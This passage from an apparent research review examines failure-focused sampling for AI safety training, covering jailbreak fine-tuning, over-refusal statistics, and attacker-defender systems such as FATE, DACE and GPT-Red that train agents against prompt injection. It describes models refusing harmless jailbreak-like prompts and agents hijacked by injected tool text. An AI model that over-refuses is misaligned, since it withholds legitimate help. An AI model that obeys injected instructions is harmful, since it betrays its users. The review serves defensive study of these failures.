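| 8B, random half plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, no extra training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half plus harmless | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half plus harmless | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

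Without harmless prompts, the choice of half made little difference because both 3B models blocked almost every attack. With harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half led to lower attack success rates on both models, by 2.8 and 3.4 percentage points.

One weakness of this result is that each arm is a single training run. Another is that fine-tuning can evidently move attack success by several points without any safety data. In a control run, the 3B model trained only on plain harmless prompts, and its attack success still fell from 20.1 to 11.8 percent, then rose to 15.7 percent at a later checkpoint. The gap does point the same way on both models, which is some reassurance. On WildGuardMix, a second set of attacks, the 8B model's attack success was 3.2 percent before training, 2.9 percent with the hardest half plus harmless prompts, and 4.4 percent with the random half, so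 the hardest half barely improved on no training.

The comparison may also understate the value of selection. The random half contains only prompts on which the model failed at least once, and it should share about half its prompts with the hardest half. Judging by the published distribution, the 8B model's average failure rate was about 38 percent on the hardest half, about 21 percent on the whole pool, and about 10 percent on all 5,000 prompts. A control drawn from all 5,000 would have been closer to an ordinary fixed mixture. Prompt order also complicates the comparison, because the first copy saw its prompts from hardest to easiest and the second saw them in random order.

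Most importantly, Gupta and colleagues selected prompts only once, for supervised fine-tuning. They measured difficulty on the starting model and never updated it, so a prompt kept its priority even if the model had since learned to handle it. No prompt appeared twice in a run, so the experiment doesn't test repeated sampling of failed cases. Supervised training also gets a usable signal from any prompt paired with a safe answer. Under GRPO, a prompt that the model fails 95 percent of the time would mostly produce groups with zero gradient, so the hardest prompts should be less useful there than in this experiment.

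### Over-refusal

Training on harmful prompts alone made the models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Every training prompt looked like a jailbreak and every target was a safe answer, so a model could do well in training by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks removed much of this over-refusal, but even the best mixed run refused more of these harmless prompts than the untrained model did.

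In the mixed runs, over-refusal was worse after training on the hardest half of the prompts: the 8B model refused 49.0 percent of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, compared with 30.0 percent after training on the random half. The percentages are consistent with a test of 210 prompts, which would make the gap 40 refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the broader range of prompts in the random half teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones more precisely. Another possibility is that the harmful intent in the hardest prompts is the best disguised, so they most resemble harmless ones.

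Part of the safety gain may therefore just be extra caution. The two 8B models trained on the random half allow a rough check. One refused 78.6 percent of these harmless prompts and let 3.1 percent of attacks through. The other, which also trained on harmless prompts, refused 30.0 percent and let 7.9 percent through. Linear interpolation between them gives an attack success rate of about 6.0 percent at a refusal rate of 49.0 percent. The model trained on the hardest half had that refusal rate and let 5.1 percent of attacks through, so only about 0.9 points of its 2.8-point advantage remain. The same calculation for the 3B model leaves 1.3 of 3.4 points. The true relationship may well be curved, but a developer could probably have gotten much of the gain by training on random prompts and adding fewer harmless ones.

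An adaptive sampler could run into this problem by accident if it counts only unsafe rollouts as failures, because harmless tasks will then have a failure rate near zero and receive the minimum share. Counting needless refusals as failures too would let the sampler raise that share when the model refuses harmless requests. After training on the random half alone, for example, the 8B model failed on 3.1 percent of attacks and 78.6 percent of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. A rule that sets shares in proportion to failure rates would then give 96 percent of the draws to the harmless prompts. None of these experiments tests such a rule.

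The share of harmless tasks varies widely across existing agent training sets. *RUBAS* trained with GRPO on 2,000 harmful cases, 235 sensitive ones and 118 harmless ones, so harmless tasks made up 5 percent of the set, compared with a third in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

### Balanced and adaptive shares in supervised training

When safety examples are scarce, how they are divided among harm categories matters, even if the division stays fixed throughout training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, which tends to erode a model's safety training. To counter this, they added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. With 150 examples chosen at random, 27.4 percent of attacks on the SALAD-Bench test succeeded. Dividing the 150 evenly among harm categories lowered this to 23.4 percent, and using only examples that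 refuse a harmful request lowered it further, to 20.4 percent. With 1,000 examples, the three figures were 7.1, 6.4 and 6.3 percent, so the advantage had mostly disappeared.

Training on more safety examples also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Pham and colleagues chose all their examples before training and left adaptive sampling to future work. Their results are consistent with the view that well-chosen fixed shares can provide much of the benefit.

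One supervised experiment compares adaptive with fixed sampling on safety data. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a developer trains a model to be safe and a customer then fine-tunes it on data that includes harmful examples. They simulated such an attack and recorded which of the developer's safety examples the model forgot. They labeled examples forgotten at least once "vulnerable" and the rest "invulnerable". During safety training, an adaptive sampler based on GDRO then drew more examples from whichever group the model was doing worse on. The method also briefly shifted the model's parameters in the direction that hurt the chosen group most, so that the model would learn to stay safe after such shifts.

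The table gives the share of answers to unseen malicious instructions that were harmful after a customer fine-tuned the model on a sentiment task with 10 percent harmful data.

| Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 32.87% |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26% |
| Fixed shares, set by the inverse of group frequency | 28.64% |
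| No groups | 26.42% |
| Adaptive shares | 20.00% |

The adaptive sampler beat fixed shares by 8.6 points, with no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. But fixed shares did slightly worse than using no groups, which is odd if balancing the groups helps. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the runs with fixed shares kept the parameter shifts. If those runs dropped the shifts, they differed from the adaptive runs in both sampling and parameter shifts. Chen and colleagues also tested only one set of fixed shares, so a tuned mixture might have done better.

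This experiment groups examples by how easily the model forgets them, and each group may contain many kinds of risk. It measures resistance to later fine-tuning rather than learning speed, and the published scores are not broken down by group. The results show that adaptive sampling can help on safety data, but they cannot show whether the weaker group caught up sooner.

### Adaptive sampling for a simulated driver

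In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) updated the sampling during reinforcement learning and measured how long the learner took to reach a threshold. The learner is a driving policy that controls steering and acceleration in short simulated traffic scenes. They trained it on 382 scenes reconstructed from real traffic logs, plus dangerous variants in which another vehicle behaves aggressively, and tested it on 98 other scenes. A crash corresponds to an unsafe rollout, and the route completion rate shows whether the car still makes progress.

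The experiment compared four ways of choosing scenes. Random sampling weights all scenes equally. Static sampling uses preset scores for complexity and risk. History-based sampling uses the policy's past performance in each scene. The proposed sampler predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene and sets the scene's weight to one minus that prediction. It updates the weights every 25,000 simulation steps. All four methods used the same generator of dangerous variants.

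| Sampling | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, aggressive traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% | Steps to route completion above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 | 601,022 |
| Static | 14.70% | 35.50% | 876,497 | not reached |
| History-based | 14.85% | 34.97% | 913,249 | 601,062 |
| Predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 | 582,638 |

The step counts are for normal traffic. The widely quoted saving of 40.6 percent compares the whole system with an older one that took 950,002 steps and used random sampling and a different generator. Compared with random sampling on the same generator, the predictive sampler took 18.6 percent fewer steps to reach the crash threshold and 3.1 percent fewer to reach the route threshold. The route difference is about 18,370 steps, which is apparently the interval between evaluations, so the predictive sampler reached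 that threshold only one evaluation earlier.

The final crash rates are uncertain too. On 98 test scenes, a difference of 3 points is about three scenes. The standard deviations are 2.57 points for random sampling and 1.78 for the predictive sampler. Mei and colleagues say only that they used multiple seeds. If they used three for each sampler, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but could easily be chance.

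History-based sampling is the closest of the four to a sampler that follows recent failures, and it performed poorly. In normal traffic, it took 32 percent more steps than random sampling to reach the crash threshold and ended with the same crash rate. In aggressive traffic, it reached a threshold of 36 percent in 12 percent fewer steps but finished slightly worse. Outdated records are a likely cause. A scene lasts at most 90 steps, so a million steps allow at least 11,000 attempts, and the library could grow to 2,292 scenes, counting up to five variants of each original. Once the library was full, the policy might meet each scene only a few times, so the record for a scene would describe a much earlier version of the policy.

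Prediction avoids the wait but requires extra work that the step counts don't include. To build the predictor, Mei and colleagues saved policies at different stages of earlier training, ran them on the scenes and recorded the outcomes. They also needed two pretrained expert policies. The predictor was right about 73 percent of the time overall. In the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, the policy failed 88.5 percent of the time.

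The sampler favours the scenes most likely to end in a crash, including those where the policy almost never succeeds. That would be risky if many crashes were unavoidable, as with Rutherford and colleagues' unsolvable levels. But further training of the generator had already cut the number of variants that a rule-based expert driver could not survive from 606 to 20. With random sampling, the improved generator alone reduced steps by 27.1 percent. This suggests that, for agent safety, removing broken scenarios may matter at least as much as choosing among the rest.

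### Agents that train on repairs of their own failures

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FATE, a method for language-model agents that use tools. The agent first attempts a set of development tasks, and automatic checks score each rollout on security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid tool use. When a rollout falls short on any of these, the agent receives the task, its failed attempt and the scores, and writes eight corrected versions.

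FATE runs each correction from the same starting state and scores it again. It discards corrections that are unhelpful, refuse unnecessarily or misuse tools. It then drops any correction that scores worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and favours those with balanced scores. FATE first trains the agent to imitate the selected corrections, 2,048 in each round, and then to write corrections using a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The standard version repeats the whole cycle twice.

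Yin and colleagues tested the agents on held-out tasks from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user's goal is legitimate, but a tool returns text meant to hijack the agent. In AgentHarm, the user's request is itself harmful. With Qwen3-8B, the hijack success rate fell from 81.2 to 54.0 percent, while completion of the user's task under attack rose from 13.2 to 39.2 percent. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9 to 12.5 percent. Four other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters improved by similar amounts.

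The agent became safer without refusing more often. On harmless tasks, completion rose from 74.2 to 83.6 percent and broad refusals fell from 10.4 to 8.2 percent. These results probably differ from those of the jailbreak experiments because of the training targets. In a good repair, the agent ignores the injected instruction and still finishes the task. Stricter filters cut hijacks further, to 51.8 percent, but lowered task completion under attack to 33.4 percent.

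FATE also reports results by category, which few methods in this area do. The table shows these results for Qwen3-8B before and after training. AgentDojo's categories are settings for the same kind of attack, while AgentHarm's are types of harm.

| Benchmark and category | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: banking | 87.5% | 59.4% | 32% |
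| AgentDojo: email | 84.0% | 56.2% | 33% |
| AgentDojo: calendar | 79.2% | 52.8% | 33% |
| AgentDojo: travel | 78.1% | 51.6% | 34% |
| AgentDojo: workspace | 77.2% | 50.0% | 35% |
| AgentHarm: cybercrime | 78.1% | 15.6% | 80% |
| AgentHarm: fraud | 75.0% | 14.1% | 81% |
| AgentHarm: physical harm | 73.4% | 12.5% | 83% |
| AgentHarm: harassment | 68.8% | 10.9% | 84% |
| AgentHarm: illicit behaviour | 64.2% | 9.4% | 85% |

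Every category improved, but the weak ones did not catch up in relative terms, and none fell below a threshold of 5 percent. The categories within each benchmark kept the same ranking, and the weakest category had the smallest relative reduction. The differences are small, and Yin and colleagues do not give the number of test tasks per category, so the safest reading is that all categories improved at about the same rate.

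FATE doesn't set category shares, so they depend on the failures it collects. A weak category supplies more failures, but the agent may write fewer acceptable repairs for it, and only acceptable repairs enter training. The category's share of the training data could then be smaller than its share of failures, as with GRPO's zero-gradient groups. The paper doesn't report the counts by category needed to check this, and its curves over successive rounds cover only whole benchmarks.

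None of its comparisons replaces the failures with an equal number of randomly chosen cases, either. The closest ones are below, again for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Successful hijacks | Task completion under attack | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Longer training without failure collection | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Imitating the failed attempts | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
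| A random repair for each failure | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

The run with longer training used the same computing budget but lacked repairs and filtering, so it cannot isolate the value of choosing failures. The "random repair" run trained only on failures and randomized only the choice of repair. It reduced hijacks by 17.0 points, compared with 27.2 for FATE, which suggests that repaired attempts are useful even when chosen at random.

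A proper control would draw the same number of development tasks at random, sample eight new attempts at each, and apply the same filters. At the start, the two groups of tasks would be much alike, because attacks succeeded on 81 percent of AgentDojo tasks and most randomly chosen attack tasks would therefore be failures too. The difference would grow only as the agent improved, and it should be largest in a pool where the agent already handles most scenarios safely.

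### Replay of past attacks during reinforcement learning

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of reinforcement learning for chat-model safety that keeps updating its estimates of failure. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other with GRPO. The attacker labels each prompt with one of 12 risk categories and one of 10 attack styles, giving 120 combinations, and earns a bonus for combinations that are rare in an archive of successful attacks. The defender trains on a mixture of new and archived attacks.

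For each archived attack, the system counts successes *s* and failures *f* and estimates the attack's success rate as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). A new entry starts with one success, so its estimate is 67 percent. Each round, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that older results count for less. After ten rounds without a replay, a new entry's estimate falls to 57 percent and becomes less certain. To choose attacks for replay, the system draws a random value from the probability distribution for each attack's success rate, as MoPPS does for mathematics problems. Unlike MoPPS, it selects the attacks with the highest values. This favors attacks that are the most likely to succeed, which may give GRPO little training signal.

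On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker not used in training, succeeded 42.8 percent of the time against the DACE defender and 54.7 percent against a defender from MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and defender together. Over-refusal hardly changed. Compliance with harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark stayed at 94.0 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 90.8 to 89.4 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. The defender's reward penalizes needless refusals, and half of the starting prompts were harmless.

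These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of replay from that of the more varied attacker. An informative control would keep the same attacker but replay the same number of archived attacks, chosen at random. The main results also combine the 12 risk categories, although the labels needed to plot them separately already exist.

*ReSI* (2026) searches for the best proportions of newly discovered attacks, earlier safety examples and general tasks, along with the best training method and settings. Adjusting these proportions could help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones, but it does not direct training towards any particular risk category.

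## Tests on held-out scenarios and on the failing items that were resampled

Retesting the agent on scenarios it recently failed is the most convenient way to check an adaptive sampler. The failure rate on those scenarios nearly always drops, but regression to the mean and memorization can both cause this.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose every scenario in a pool has a true failure rate of 30 percent. The agent makes four rollouts on each, and the sampler flags any scenario with at least three failures. The chance that it flags a given scenario is

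$$4(0.3)^3(0.7) + (0.3)^4 = 0.0756 + 0.0081 \approx 0.084$$

In a pool of 1,000 scenarios, the sampler flags about 84, and their measured failure rate is about 77 percent. If the agent retries them without training in between, it fails 30 percent of the time, because these scenarios were never harder than the others. The apparent 47-point improvement comes entirely from selecting scenarios that the agent had failed unusually often by chance.

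Counting "fixed" scenarios is just as misleading. If a flagged scenario counts as fixed once four new rollouts contain at most one failure, about 65 percent of the flagged scenarios will pass the first retest without any learning. Among the scenarios that the sampler did not flag, the measured failure rate rises from about 26 percent back to 30 percent on a retest, which could look like forgetting.

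In a real pool, some scenarios are harder than others, so the flagged ones are partly hard and partly unlucky. The expected failure rate on a retest is then

$$f_{\text{retest}} = \bar f + r\,(f_{\text{measured}} - \bar f), \qquad r = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *f̄* is the pool's average failure rate, *n* is the number of rollouts used for flagging, and *ρ* is the correlation between rollouts on the same scenario. The formula is exact if the true failure rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1) and approximate otherwise. In the table, the average failure rate is fixed at 30 percent and the flagging rule at three failures out of four rollouts.

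| Correlation *ρ* | Scenarios flagged | Measured failure rate | Failure rate on a retest without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally hard) | 8% | 77% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 82% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 89% | 77% |

Developers can correct for this selection effect with little extra work by running the flagged scenarios again before training and using only the new results as the baseline. They can also compare two trained agents on the same list of failures, provided neither agent produced the list, because selection then affects both equally. SwS's gains on previously failed problems came from this kind of comparison, which makes them more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

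### Test sets in order of distance from training

Even a real improvement on the flagged scenarios may come from memorization. Tests further from the training data rule this out step by step. The table lists these tests, starting with the closest to the training data.

| Test set | What a low failure rate shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled items | The agent handles the scenarios it practised most | Memorized details of those scenarios |
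| Pool items rarely drawn | The improvement extends beyond the most-practised scenarios | These were easy from the start, or a few draws were enough to memorize them |
| Fresh scenarios from the same template | The agent doesn't depend on particular names, files or amounts | It recognizes the template |
| New templates in the category | It has learned something about the type of risk | It depends on familiar tools |
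| A new tool domain | Its caution carries over to unfamiliar tools | It recognizes the style of whoever wrote the attacks |
| A new source of attacks | Its protection extends beyond one author or generator | The new attacks are weak |

A data-leakage template might ask the agent to summarize a customer file for a public channel when the file contains a password. A fresh scenario from that template would change the customer, the file and the password. A new template might ask the agent to attach error logs to a bug report when the logs contain an access key. A new tool domain could present the same risk in a hospital's booking system. A new source of attacks could be another attacker model or a group of human testers. For categories that have no attacker, such as accidental deletion, scenarios written by a different team can be used instead.

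A failure-based sampler seldom draws scenarios that the agent handles well, so a low failure rate on rarely drawn scenarios is unsurprising. The informative figure is the change in failure rate from a fresh measurement before training, or the difference from an agent trained on a fixed mixture.

Each test set also needs harmless counterparts, because an agent that refuses everything passes all six.

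### Memorization when reinforcement learning repeats prompts

Recent measurements of memorization come mainly from mathematics, where researchers can easily compare training problems with new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem. Success rates on training and validation problems rose together for five epochs. Over the next 15, the training rate climbed from 68.7 to 77.1 percent while the validation rate stayed at about 72 percent.

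The gap between training and validation therefore moved from about −3 points to +5. This change is more informative than the gap's size at either point, because the two sets contain different problems. A developer watching only the training curve would have seen 15 epochs of steady progress, though almost none of it carried over to new problems. By the end, the model had attempted each training problem 160 times.

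The extra epochs also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. On two harder benchmarks, average single-attempt success rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between epochs 5 and 20, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the untrained model. This gives some support for concentrating on failures, but doing so requires an algorithm that can learn from groups with no successes, which GRPO cannot do. The 256-attempt score also matters less for safety, where one safe attempt in 256 is not enough.

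Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how much repetition is harmful in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and kept the total amount of training data fixed, so a smaller set of problems meant more repeats of each. Up to 25 repeats did not significantly worsen results on 500 held-out problems, but at 100 repeats the models clearly overfitted.

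These limits are easy to exceed in a small category. The smallest category in the invented pool has 50 of the 1,000 scenarios. In a run of 12,800 draws, like the longest in *AgentDoG 1.5*, a proportional mixture draws each of those 50 about 13 times, a uniform mixture over five categories about 51 times, and an adaptive sampler that gives the category 35 percent of the draws about 90 times. Sampling by individual scenario would draw the hardest few well over 100 times, even though the pool average is only 13. The thresholds from mathematics may not apply to agents, but the number of draws per scenario is easy to record.

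A model trained repeatedly on the same problem can still improve on new ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Training accuracy approached 100 percent within 100 steps, yet average test accuracy rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. In a separate run on a different problem, average test accuracy rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

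The model eventually overfit, but only after about 1,800 steps on the first problem and 1,400 on the second, or more than a million rollouts each. Its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Much of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Before training, it could do nearly every step of the second problem. Wang and colleagues also found that training with only a bonus for varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, warn that models in the Qwen2.5-Math family can improve from spurious rewards, and advise against using them as the only testbed.

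An agent that can already recognize a trap but often ignores it might likewise need only a few training scenarios, repeated many times. But a habit of refusing could generalize from those scenarios just as easily.

Training reward can also rise while test performance barely changes. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, kept only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. The ordinary version earned much higher training rewards, but its test accuracy was only marginally better. However, removing the other components lowered scores on a safety benchmark.

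*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model for about 13 epochs to write programs that an automatic checker can verify. Validation reward was lower than training reward on average. It peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and later training showed signs of over-optimization.

Adaptive sampling could in principle reduce memorization. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) studies agents that play video games on a fixed set of levels. It argues that an agent overfits when its behaviour depends on which level it is in, and that some levels encourage this more than others. Sampling levels less often when the agent already predicts its future reward on them well can therefore narrow the performance gap between training levels and new ones, compared with uniform sampling. GRPO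 does not train a predictor of future reward, so this mechanism may not apply to it.

A more direct safeguard is to limit repetition. Baroian and Berger reuse prompts that the model solves about half the time, but with a waiting period between uses and a cap on the total. They mix these prompts with new ones and report faster early gains in accuracy. A safety sampler could apply the same limits to each scenario.

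### New wording and new domains

An agent that hasn't memorized individual scenarios can still depend on their format. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) measures how much accuracy changes when a test uses different prompt templates. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 lost almost no accuracy on average before training, but lost 2.9 points after GRPO with a single template. A test set that reused the training template would not have revealed this drop.

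Results in new domains vary more. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Most improved in unfamiliar environments, though they did much better in the one they had trained in. Some got worse, such as a 7-billion-parameter model whose score on the shopping task WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world.

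*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which scores in unseen environments dropped as training continued, while scores in the training domain improved. Tan and colleagues saw little change in programming and science performance after training on mathematics, and the largest models in that comparison got worse at logic puzzles.

These studies measure ability, and safety may transfer differently. An agent that gets worse at using unfamiliar tools may look safer because it fails to complete harmful actions. Measuring its completion rate on harmless tasks in the new domain would reveal this.

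### The training, validation and out-of-distribution split in A3

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built two of these distances into an automated system for repairing safety failures in chat models. Their Automated Alignment Agent, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, starts from one example of bad behaviour. It proposes "hypotheses", each describing a type of query that might cause similar failures, and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each. It uses the failure rates on earlier hypotheses to propose new ones.

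The system assigns 70 percent of the data to training, 20 percent to validation and 10 percent to an out-of-distribution test. Training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, so validation is like testing on new scenarios from a familiar template. The out-of-distribution queries come from hypotheses that differ substantially from the training ones, so they are closer to new templates in the same category.

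A second agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the weight of each hypothesis and other settings based on earlier results. The goal is a failure rate below 5 percent, with little loss of general ability and as few needless refusals or corrections as possible. Zhang and colleagues picked the best of 30 iterations by validation score, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic, so the out-of-distribution test is a better guide.

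For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false claim, the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B failed on 5.3 percent of out-of-distribution queries and was overly defensive on 1.1 percent of harmless ones. This narrowly misses the goal, but ten rounds of five or six hypotheses would leave only about 110 harmful queries for the test, so the true failure rate could be between about 2 and 11 percent. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the rate fell from 68 to 42 percent. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but a developer who had only the first result would probably have been too confident.

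One baseline, which resembles failure-based selection, generated ten times as many prompts as it needed and trained only on the tenth that drew the worst responses, paired with corrected answers. On jailbreaks that combine several simpler tricks, the resulting model failed on 19 percent of validation queries and 12.7 percent of out-of-distribution ones.

The supposedly more distant test was easier for this baseline. The baseline's training prompts did not come from A3's hypotheses, so the validation set was not especially close to its training data. Distance has to be measured from each method's own training data, and a more distant test is not always harder.

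Zhang and colleagues attribute A3's advantage over this baseline to adaptive query generation and reweighting. The comparison changes both, so it cannot show how much reweighting contributed. A3 also uses supervised fine-tuning, and its models have no tools to misuse.

### Held-out attacks in GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system for tool-using agents. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, while training defender models to resist them and still finish their original tasks. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones, so the training data keeps shifting towards the defenders' current weaknesses.

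A controlled experiment with a smaller defender compared three sources of attacks: a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and refine them, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the co-trained attacker improved fastest on held-out tests of direct injections, which arrive in a user's message, and reached the highest final robustness.

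This is good evidence that training data should adapt to the defender, but it doesn't test changing the shares of fixed categories, because the co-trained attacker writes new attacks instead of drawing from a fixed pool. Training an attacker also takes compute that a frozen one doesn't need.

The attackers could overfit too. Those that trained while the defender stayed fixed did better against that defender but worse against others.

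For the production model GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out data at several distances:

- They measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- In each broad domain, such as web search or function calling, they kept one dataset out of training.
- They kept the whole domain of agentic coding out of training.

By the end of training, the model resisted more than 50 percent of attacks in each of these tests, and 89 percent in the best one. Errors in the labels and scoring keep any model from reaching 100 percent, but even the best result, an 11 percent failure rate, would not close a category under a 5 percent threshold.

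In the split by attack strength, GPT-5.6 became more robust to strong attacks after training on weaker ones, so practice on the hardest cases is not essential. A failure-based sampler would instead train on the strongest attacks, but without a run trained on the stronger half, it is unknown whether that would have worked better.

Selecting the strongest attacks also causes some regression to the mean. Averaging over several trials reduces this. Measuring robustness with new rollouts throughout training shows the improvement without relying on the scores used for selection.

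Other tests used a different source of attacks or different scenarios. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, after a manual check corrected one grading error. But those attacks were fixed in advance, so they could not be adapted to GPT-5.6. In new scenarios modelled on the same competition, GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied the training data, could query GPT-5.6 and refine its attacks. It succeeded less than 4 percent of the time.

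The largest improvements are between model versions. On one class of difficult direct injections, robustness was 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 and 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. These versions differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, including their general training and capabilities. Intermediate versions from GPT-5.2 onwards had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The comparison therefore cannot show which change made the newer model more robust on this test.

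### Earlier studies of examples written to fool a model

Researchers studied a related question before language-model agents existed. In adversarial data collection, people see a model's answers and try to write examples it gets wrong. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested in a randomized study whether such examples make better training data.

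They randomly assigned workers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling a particular model or with no model involved. They then built three training sets of equal size. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions written with no model involved. The table shows the share of questions that another model, RoBERTa, answered exactly right after training on each set of about 11,300 questions.

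| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: adversarial questions from earlier work | Test: ordinary questions | Test: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| Random draw from the adversarial group | 48.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 12.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them.

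The middle row is the most relevant to adaptive sampling. Models trained on questions drawn at random from the adversarial group did nearly as well on adversarial tests as models trained only on questions that had fooled BERT, and clearly better on ordinary tests.

A likely explanation for the loss is that selecting failures changed the mix of questions. In the development set, for example, only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. A safety sampler could cause the same shift within a category by repeatedly drawing one unusual type of scenario. Memorization cannot explain the loss, because both kinds of training set contained new questions.

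Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to the training data made the adversarial questions competitive on more of the outside datasets. This is a reason to keep a substantial share of ordinary draws, as *UI-Mate* does.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of data collection was not enough. They ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements about ten passages. They either wrote without a model, tried to fool a fixed model, or tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test set about the same passages without trying to fool any model.

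Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but the order had reversed by round 20, so stopping after four rounds would have led to the wrong choice of method. At round 20, the model trained on data from the updated opponent was 84.4 percent accurate and made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79 percent accuracy for ordinary data. Updating the opponent also beat keeping it fixed, by a smaller but statistically significant margin.

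The adaptive examples were more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, which probably explains part of their advantage. A sampler that returns to the same failed scenarios adds no such variety. Wallace and colleagues improved the model on new statements about familiar passages, but not measurably elsewhere. On two outside test sets, the models trained on each of the three kinds of data did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from.

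## Comparisons that separate generalization from memorization

If adaptive sampling closes a weak category sooner than a uniform mixture does, the gain may come from giving that category a larger share on average, from changing its share at the right times, or from repeating hard scenarios until the agent memorizes them. Comparing two training methods cannot separate these causes, so the proposed experiment compares eight, called arms.

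### Scenarios and training arms

The design has five safety categories and uses 102,400 rollouts (400 steps of 32 groups, with eight rollouts per group), the same length as the longest *AgentDoG 1.5* run. A generator writes a large bank of scenarios from templates. The team randomly divides this bank into a fixed training pool, a supply of new training scenarios, and several test sets. The new scenarios come from the same bank as the pool because scenarios written later, or with a better model, could differ in quality as well as novelty. The team also keeps some templates out of training.

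The pool holds 200 scenarios per category, so a uniform mixture is also proportional to the pool. One arm therefore serves as both baselines.

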